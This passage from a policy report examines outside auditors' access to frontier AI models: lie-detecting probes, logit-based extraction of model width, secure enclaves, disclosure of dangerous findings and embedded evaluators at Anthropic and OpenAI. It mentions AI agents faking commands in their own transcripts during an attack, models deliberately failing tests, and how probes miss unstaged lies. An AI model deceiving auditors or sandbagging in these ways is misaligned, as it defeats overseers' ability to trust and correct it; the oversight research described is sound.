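The rules on using incident records in court should follow the pilots' bargain more closely than the bill does. If a company files a near-miss report on time and in good faith, neither the report nor its coded entry should be usable as evidence against it. The protection should not cover deaths, serious harm or deliberate concealment. Courts should still be able to demand the original logs from the company, which should have to keep them for several years so that it can't report an incident and then delete the proof. Lawyers should not be able to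 get the same material from researchers, or companies would have good reason to keep researchers out.

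## Access to model internals

Some of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face faked commands in their own transcripts. When investigators can't trust what a model writes, they have good reason to examine its internals. AI companies seldom allow this because the internals can reveal how they built the model, and anyone with the full weights could run it. Experiments published in November suggest that auditors often need access to more than a model's answers but much less than its weights.

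### From answers to weights

A language model generates text one token at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, changes them in dozens of successive layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A company can give outsiders access to any stage of this process.

The table shows what each kind of access would offer an evaluator who suspects that a model is failing a biology test on purpose.

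| Access | How she could test her suspicion | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Reword the questions and see whether the score changes | Enough text to train an imitation |
| Token probabilities | See whether the model nearly chose the right answer each time it gave a wrong one | Some of the model's dimensions |
| Activations | Train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the patterns that accompany deliberate mistakes | More of the design, and clues to defeating the safeguards |
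| Gradients | Calculate which small changes to the prompt or the activations would raise the score most | Possibly some of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score jumps | Ways to remove the safeguards |
| Weights | All of the above, on her own computers | The whole model, permanently |

People in the field group access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as access to the model's answers. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, some activations and ordinary fine-tuning. White-box access adds gradients, all the activations, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses. Even white-box access doesn't require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights,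 since the company can run the evaluator's calculations on its own servers.

An evaluator with black-box access can still get much more than a customer does. The company can show her the model's raw reasoning, turn off its filters, or provide a version that was never trained to refuse requests. Without these, she can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous question could have answered it.

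Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers saves evaluators a lot of work when a behaviour is rare. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering yes to a question, an evaluator who sees only answers would have to ask about 30,000 times to be 95% sure of seeing a yes, while one who sees the probabilities has to ask only once. This works best for short answers, because a model can phrase a long one in many ways.

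Deeper access helps little if evaluators don't have time to use it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to build a probe and replace it if it doesn't work.

### How much access an auditor needs

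Goyal and colleagues measured how much each level of access helps auditors. They trained probes to do three auditing jobs and varied each probe's depth of access to the model, number of queries, and size (a proxy for the auditor's computing power). They ran every combination 64 times.

| | Measuring fairness | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
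| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Seeing several layers | Seeing one layer |

In the first job, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves loans for 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the gap is 0.15. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs doesn't need to know how the classifier produced them.

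The second job was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes sent the response to a similar input that the classifier had judged differently. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The total is about 0.69, so even with full access, the average probe would get nearly a third of such comparisons wrong. Auditors need access to do this job, but access doesn't make their conclusions reliable.

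For the third job, the language models labeled statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. Probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 replies but no access to the model's layers. With access to the layer nearest the output, they scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

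The benefit of full access varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of one model could easily require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, models facing a potentially harmful request picked a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. Probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing, and did slightly better with probabilities alone than with the model's layers. Probes with access to model internals tended to get worse at spotting new kinds of lies when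 given more training data.

A likely explanation is that the training lies came from models instructed to deceive. A probe can do well by recognising traces of those instructions, which are absent when nobody has told the model to lie. An evaluator who built a detector from staged lies could therefore get a nearly perfect score and still miss real ones.

These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The classifiers had five inputs and fewer than 900 weights each, and the language models were all open-weight and far smaller than the best commercial systems. Some of the charts also show only the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes work.

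The experiments also tested no access deeper than activations, so they don't show what gradients, fine-tuning or weights would add. Other evidence is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used activations did only slightly better than those that used the text.

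The results can still help auditors negotiate access. An auditor measuring fairness loses little by giving up access to the model's layers in return for more queries. An auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers should not accept that trade, because no number of yes-or-no answers would reveal the fraud.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

A model's width is the number of values in each list that passes between its layers. Companies often keep it secret because it indicates roughly how large the model is, but anyone who sees enough of the model's output scores can work out the width.

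In its last step, the model multiplies its final list of values, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get the scores:

scores = W × h.

If the width is d, W has d columns, and every set of scores is a weighted sum of those columns. The scores can therefore vary in only d independent ways, even if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. Here is a toy model with a four-word vocabulary and a width of two.

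| | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after prompt A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores after prompt B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Scores after prompt C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The scores for C are exactly three times those for A minus those for B. The scores for any other prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for A and B. An attacker can find the model's width by collecting sets of scores until every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets.

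Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final table of weights, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, from two of OpenAI's older commercial models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), published the same month, put GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at 4,096.

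The attack needed scores for tokens far down the list, which the interfaces did not normally show. Customers could make any token appear by raising its score. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made the attack harder.

A rival can't work out a model's size from its width alone. A standard model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, so one with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion. But the attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, and some designs have many times more weights at the same width.

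The leak can also help auditors. Different models' scores vary in different ways, so *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* suggests using them to check which model an interface is serving. If auditors and customers could both see the scores, a company would find it harder to secretly give auditors a safer model than it gives customers.

Companies can release activations without revealing the model's width. The lie-detecting probes used only a summary of 256 numbers per reply for each layer. For one layer and 3,000 replies, that is 768,000 numbers, fewer than in a small digital photograph. These summaries can vary in at most 256 independent ways, even if the model is 40 times as wide, so counting those ways would not reveal the width. An AI company could compute the summaries itself and release only those, but an auditor would then need to check that they came from the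 right model.

No such technique works for a full set of weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the LLaMA leak as an example of accidental exposure, one of seven security risks they identify. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

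The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The summary lists six kinds of access, from asking the model questions to using the computers that run it, but the matrix has eight rows. This table shows the ratings for three kinds of access, along with some of the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Suggested control |
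|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | A protected environment that weights can't leave |
| Reconstruction from knowledge of how the company built it | Low | Medium | Not rated | Interfaces limited to the agreed tests |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High | None listed |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning |
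| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Software that blocks leaks, and staff training |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium | Physical security keys |
| Access that outlasts the project | Medium | Not rated | High | Logins that expire automatically |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. A "high" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. They also rate an eighth category, weaponisation, which covers the harm an attacker might do with the model afterwards.

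The matrix's biggest weakness is that it puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, when they should be in separate rows. A request for 256 numbers per reply therefore gets the same "high" rating for theft risk as a request for the whole model, and a cautious company could cite the matrix to refuse both.

The missing control for tampering is easier to fix. The company could let evaluators change only a separate copy of the model on its servers and then delete that copy, so none of their changes would reach the public.

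Google has an interest in how much access outsiders get, and the matrix rates the dangers of granting access but not of refusing it. Still, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want companies to match their precautions to each evaluation, which would not help a company looking for an excuse to refuse access.

### Experiments on a model that stays put

Researchers can already experiment on the internals of very large models without having a copy of them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two tools for this. A researcher writes a short program, for example one that switches off part of a layer and records how the model's answer changes. NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, a shared service that runs it on a model spread over many GPUs. NDIF sends back only the results the researcher asked for.

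NDIF runs models whose weights are already public, such as Llama 3.1 405B, so it has no weights to protect. An AI company that offered the same service for a private model would have to stop researchers from requesting the weights. Staff or software could check the list of operations before running it and reject any step that copies weights or returns more numbers than the project needs.

When auditors use a hosted service, the company sees every experiment they run. If it sees the questions in a secret safety test, it could train its next model to pass, deliberately or by accident. Auditors could avoid this by running the test on their own computers, but then they would need the model's weights.

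### Keeping both sides' secrets

A trusted execution environment can hide both the weights from the evaluator and the test from the company. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains the two features that make this possible. The chip encrypts the protected area's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. The chip also measures the software as it loads and signs the result, using a chain of keys that leads back to the manufacturer. This second feature, called attestation, lets people check remotely what the machine is running before they trust it.

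To use such an environment, the company and the evaluator first read and approve the program that will run the test. The chip loads the program and signs its measurement. Each side checks that the measurement matches what it approved before sending its secret data in encrypted form. The company sends the weights, and the evaluator sends the questions. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test, and sends the results to the recipients both sides agreed on. It then shuts down and erases everything else.

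Both sides have to read the program carefully, because attestation proves only that the approved code ran. If that code writes the questions to a file for the company, the chip will still run it.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how each side also supplied a fake version of its material in the same format, so a researcher could write and debug the test without seeing the originals. The researcher could still see the model's architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real evaluation.

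In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners repeated the exercise with model weights and test prompts that were actually secret. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilot, says this was probably the first time the technology had protected one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark from each other.

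*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the benefit to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam. The comparison is fair, but this evaluation was easy to arrange because Google risked much less with Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation, than it would have with its best model.

The evaluators in this pilot also saw only the model's answers. But with the same method, the approved program could run a lie detector on the model's activations and send back one score per reply. This would let an auditor benefit from the model's internals without anyone outside the company seeing them.

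Attestation does not show whether the model being tested is the one customers use. A company could put a well-behaved model in the protected area and sell a different one. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way for hardware to attest to the properties of large models as well as the software around them. A company could use something similar to prove that its public service runs the weights the auditor tested.

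### Attacks on the chips

The chip protects both sides' secrets, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the security of such chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected area by attaching a device to the server's memory. Fixing the underlying weakness would require changing the hardware.

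An attacker has to reach the machine, so a guarded data centre protects well against outsiders but much less against its owner. Google's pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' prompts were safe from Google only as long as nobody with access to the servers tampered with them. A few benchmark questions would not have been worth the risk of a scandal to Google, but a government's secret tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks would be more valuable to steal.

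Such tests could run in a third party's data centre, as in the 2024 pilot, which used Microsoft's cloud, but the AI company would then have to send its weights there. For its most capable models, it would be safer to keep the servers at the company and let the evaluator inspect and seal them before the test.

Guards and seals don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors. A flaw like this can also endanger a model running on an NVIDIA GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU relies on a protected area in the processor beside it, so an attacker who takes over that area can undermine the GPU's protection.

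Protected chips also can't force a company to cooperate. *PAL*M* excludes denial of service and physical attacks from its security guarantees. A company that controls the machine could switch it off halfway through an embarrassing test. The evaluator would at least know this had happened, and the contract should let her publish that fact.

### The cost in time

The protection slows computation only slightly. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 chips at under 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that a well-tuned system on the newer Blackwell chips ran almost as fast as an unprotected one.

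Coordinating people takes longer than the computation. Agreeing on the 2024 test and running it took 28 minutes, only 71 seconds of which was computing time, even though everyone was on the same call and the test used only five rows of data. At that rate, trying 50 versions of a probe would require both organisations to be on a call for more than 22 hours. A real evaluation would also involve lawyers and security staff, who would take longer to approve the release of anything from a frontier model than from GPT-2.

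The two sides could avoid most of this by approving types of experiment instead of individual runs. For example, they could agree to let a researcher train any probe on a given layer, as long as only the probe's scores, up to a set number, leave the protected area. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. A standard list of permitted experiments would be a useful start, because companies and evaluators could then stop negotiating the same terms for every model.

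## Findings too dangerous to publish

Enclaves and protected chips keep records secret while researchers analyze them. These protections don't help when the finding itself is dangerous, such as a reliable way to make an agent ignore its restrictions. Someone then has to decide how much of the finding to publish.

### Why privacy methods don't help

The criminologist who studies coding agents might find an instruction that 4,000 users have tried and that gets past a common safeguard in 62% of attempts. Her result would pass any privacy check, but anyone who read the instruction could use it.

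Noise and minimum group sizes protect the people whose records a researcher studies, but they don't protect everyone else from dangerous findings. A minimum group size can even make the published results more dangerous, because it removes tricks that only one person tried and keeps those that thousands of people have used.

Leaving out the instruction used to bypass a safeguard makes a finding safer to publish, but failure rates alone can still help an attacker. If a table shows that one safeguard fails in 2% of attempts and another in 40%, a criminal knows to target the second one first.

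### Reviewing a dangerous finding

A reviewer should first ask what harm the finding could do, who could do that harm only by using the finding, and whether anyone can fix the problem. The answer to the last question largely determines what the researcher can publish.

| Finding | Can anyone fix it? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one website's software | Yes, usually within weeks | Everything, once the owner has fixed it |
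| An instruction that defeats a model's safeguards | Partly, because a reworded version may still work | How often the safeguards fail, but not the instruction |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Yes, but replacing it everywhere takes years | Which systems to replace, and how urgently |
| A missing step in making a weapon | No | At most the general conclusion |

The reviewer then separates the claim from the method. The criminologist's claim is that a common safeguard fails in 62% of attempts, and her method is the instruction. Customers and lawmakers mostly need the claim, but other scientists also need the method to check it.

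Next, the criminologist tells whoever can fix the problem, which may not be the company whose records she used. If five AI companies bought the safeguard from the same supplier, she has to warn the supplier and the other four companies. Her access agreement should explicitly allow this, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop her from warning the host company's competitors.

She then waits until an agreed date. If the fix works, she may be able to publish everything. If it doesn't, she publishes a reduced version, and the full version stays in the enclave for vetted researchers who need to check it.

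### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have followed similar steps, called coordinated disclosure, for decades. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, which has a set period to fix it before the details are published. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days, and if the maker meets that deadline, users get another 30 days to install the fix. It allows only seven days if criminals are already using the flaw.

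The person who finds a software flaw decides when to publish it, which gives the software's maker a reason to fix it quickly. But a rigid deadline can expose users unnecessarily. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google added a grace period for such cases the next month.

Long delays also raise the problem of whom to tell before publication. In June 2017 researchers warned Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in most modern processors. The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months because so much software had to change. Intel told some large customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wall Street Journal. It did not tell the US government's cybersecurity team, which learned of the flaws when they became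 public in January 2018.

### The bird flu papers

Coordinated disclosure relies on somebody being able to fix the problem. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Nobody could patch this as they would a software flaw. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

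The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked an outside panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to read both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately.

Nobody found a way to share the full papers with selected readers only. Countries with bird flu outbreaks had good reason to want the details, because they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. But no organisation was ready to hold the papers, decide who could read them and stop readers from passing them on. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay.

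The board met again in March, considered revised papers and new information, and changed its mind. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both were published in full by the end of June. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result. The board could only advise, so the authors and journals decided whether to publish. The Dutch government, however, made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

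The review also came too late, after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta. An AI access panel could avoid both mistakes by asking about dangerous results when it approves a project and deciding then who would keep the full version.

### Classified research

When a government classifies research, officials decide who may read it. Scientists with security clearances accept this as a condition of their work, and many must also submit later writing for approval. The system works less well when officials apply it to people who never agreed to it.

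Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had cryptography largely to itself. Academics then began to make important discoveries in the field. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a study group proposed a voluntary system in which cryptographers would send their papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its objections.

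Compulsory secrecy returned in 1987, when the US Army obtained an order covering work by three scientists in Israel who had applied for an American patent. The order forbade them to discuss their results, though it could not keep the work secret because they had already presented it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within weeks.

### The cryptography restrictions of December 2026

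The NSA is now involved in a similar dispute over discoveries made with AI. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Private talks had been going on since the summer.

On 2 December, US agencies told the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They disclosed the claim and withheld the method, as a reviewer might advise, but the claim was too vague. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that day that it was unclear whether the warning referred to papers Anthropic had published two days earlier about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography,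 fell sharply in price. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared up some of the confusion in a joint statement. They had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption rules meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks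 on widely used encryption.

The statement doesn't mention a pause in research. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) says two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports that the government asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

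According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and demanding to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research.

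A clearance rule could shut out many of the companies' foreign experts. One source said some non-U.S. cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as the scientists in Israel were forbidden to discuss theirs in 1987.

### Should the research stop?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that limiting disclosure is different from slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop looking for weaknesses, adversaries can still find them, and defenders will learn of them later. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company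 that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Better security would reduce that risk without stopping the research, but it might take months to put in place, so a short pause could make sense until then.

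A long pause is harder to justify. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up almost two-thirds of the lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not.

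Delaying publication makes more sense, because defenders can use the time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, while federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. A 90-day deadline would therefore be far too short. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption can't protect a message that someone has already copied. The people who sent those messages have reason to want to know soon which systems are weak, even if they never learn how the attacks work.

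Anthropic handled its lattice results much more openly. It showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that included some of those cryptographers, explained that using the new attack against current standards would take vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical. This made openness much safer than it would be for a practical attack. CIRG also urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models' attacks and how much effort went into the attempts. Such reports help defenders choose which systems to use, and a research pause prevents these results as well as the dangerous discoveries.

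### When "dangerous" means "embarrassing"

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would endanger national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It showed that the Air Force had failed to make changes meant to prevent engine fires, and it contained no details of the secret equipment on board.

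Companies can also cite danger to block publication. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded a London court to stop researchers from publishing a weakness in the anti-theft chips of many cars, though the researchers had warned the chip's maker months earlier. Volkswagen had a genuine concern, because it could not easily replace the chips in cars it had already sold. But the paper appeared in 2015 with only one sentence removed.

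Separating the claim from the method helps expose this tactic. A company that asks the criminologist to remove the dangerous instruction from her paper is probably worried about misuse. If it also wants to remove the embarrassing 62% failure rate, it should have to explain how an attacker could use that number.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have a good reason to hide exactly when they discovered these weaknesses, since the dates could help others judge how quickly AI can find them. But the dates would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

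Governments can hide their reasons as well as their findings. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks its response to the encryption findings was sensible. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that a June executive order gave the government early access to models based on a classified threshold, and asks what recourse people have when they are refused access. It contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out regulators' powers publicly.

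### Keeping the label honest

The easiest remedy is to require written reasons from whoever withholds a finding. The reasons should identify the passage, the harm, and the people who could do that harm only with the passage's help. Citing "national security" or "could enable misuse" should not be enough. A dishonest reviewer can still invent a plausible danger, but would have to defend it later.

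The published version should also mark where something is missing. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the maker and product and giving the deadline, but no technical details. Anthropic published the share of clusters it altered or removed in its 2026 pilot, which was under 4% in each study. Readers can tell from such a figure how much is missing, but not how important it is. Even a marked gap can sometimes help an attacker by showing where to look.

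An independent second reader can judge the withheld part of a finding. This is the most useful remedy, because other readers have to trust someone who has seen the full finding. The second reader must have the right expertise and no financial ties to the company. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography, it should not also control who gets one to review its decisions, because it could then exclude its critics.

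A time limit on secrecy makes the company or agency justify it again, instead of leaving the researcher to keep asking for permission to publish. A 2009 executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to avoid embarrassment, and makes most secrets public automatically after 25 years. That is far too slow for AI, where a 90-day limit would suit most findings about models, with extensions if the second reader agrees that the danger remains. Instructions for making weapons would probably need indefinite extensions.

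Appeals can correct mistakes that the first reviewers have no reason to admit. A US government panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released at least part of the material in most of the cases it has decided. This suggests that a second group of officials, equally concerned with security, often finds that the first group withheld too much. People tend to appeal the decisions they think are weakest, though, so the panel's record doesn't show that most decisions to withhold are wrong.

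Such appeals can take years. CIRG finished its first assessment of Anthropic's mathematics in two weeks, so an AI company could reasonably give a second reader the same time to decide whether a paragraph is dangerous. If the second reader misses the deadline, the claim should be published without the method.

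## Evaluators working inside the company

A second reader can judge one withheld paragraph, but knowing what else is missing requires access to most of a company's records. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators into their offices. These evaluators see more than almost any other outsider, but the companies still control much of what they can publish.

### From pledges to contracts

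METR had been reading Anthropic's confidential material for about a year before it began working inside the company. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, using the unredacted version Anthropic gave it, and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). METR had one month for its study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early this year.

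In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, according to the text quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

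Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because a company could keep it while showing these outsiders much less than an employee sees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, which studies model internals; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented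 these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The terms compared

The fullest accounts of the terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
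|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
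| What the company can remove | Material in predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI chose to limit this phase to one run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which may well make the models safer but is not an independent audit.

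Both companies provide the equipment and workspace, which keeps confidential files off the evaluators' own laptops, as an enclave would. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but OpenAI could still limit the work by providing too little computing time. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

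Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst term in the table. An unreleased model carried out most of July's attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the board's committee, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. The ban should at least expire after a fixed period, whether or not OpenAI ever releases the model.

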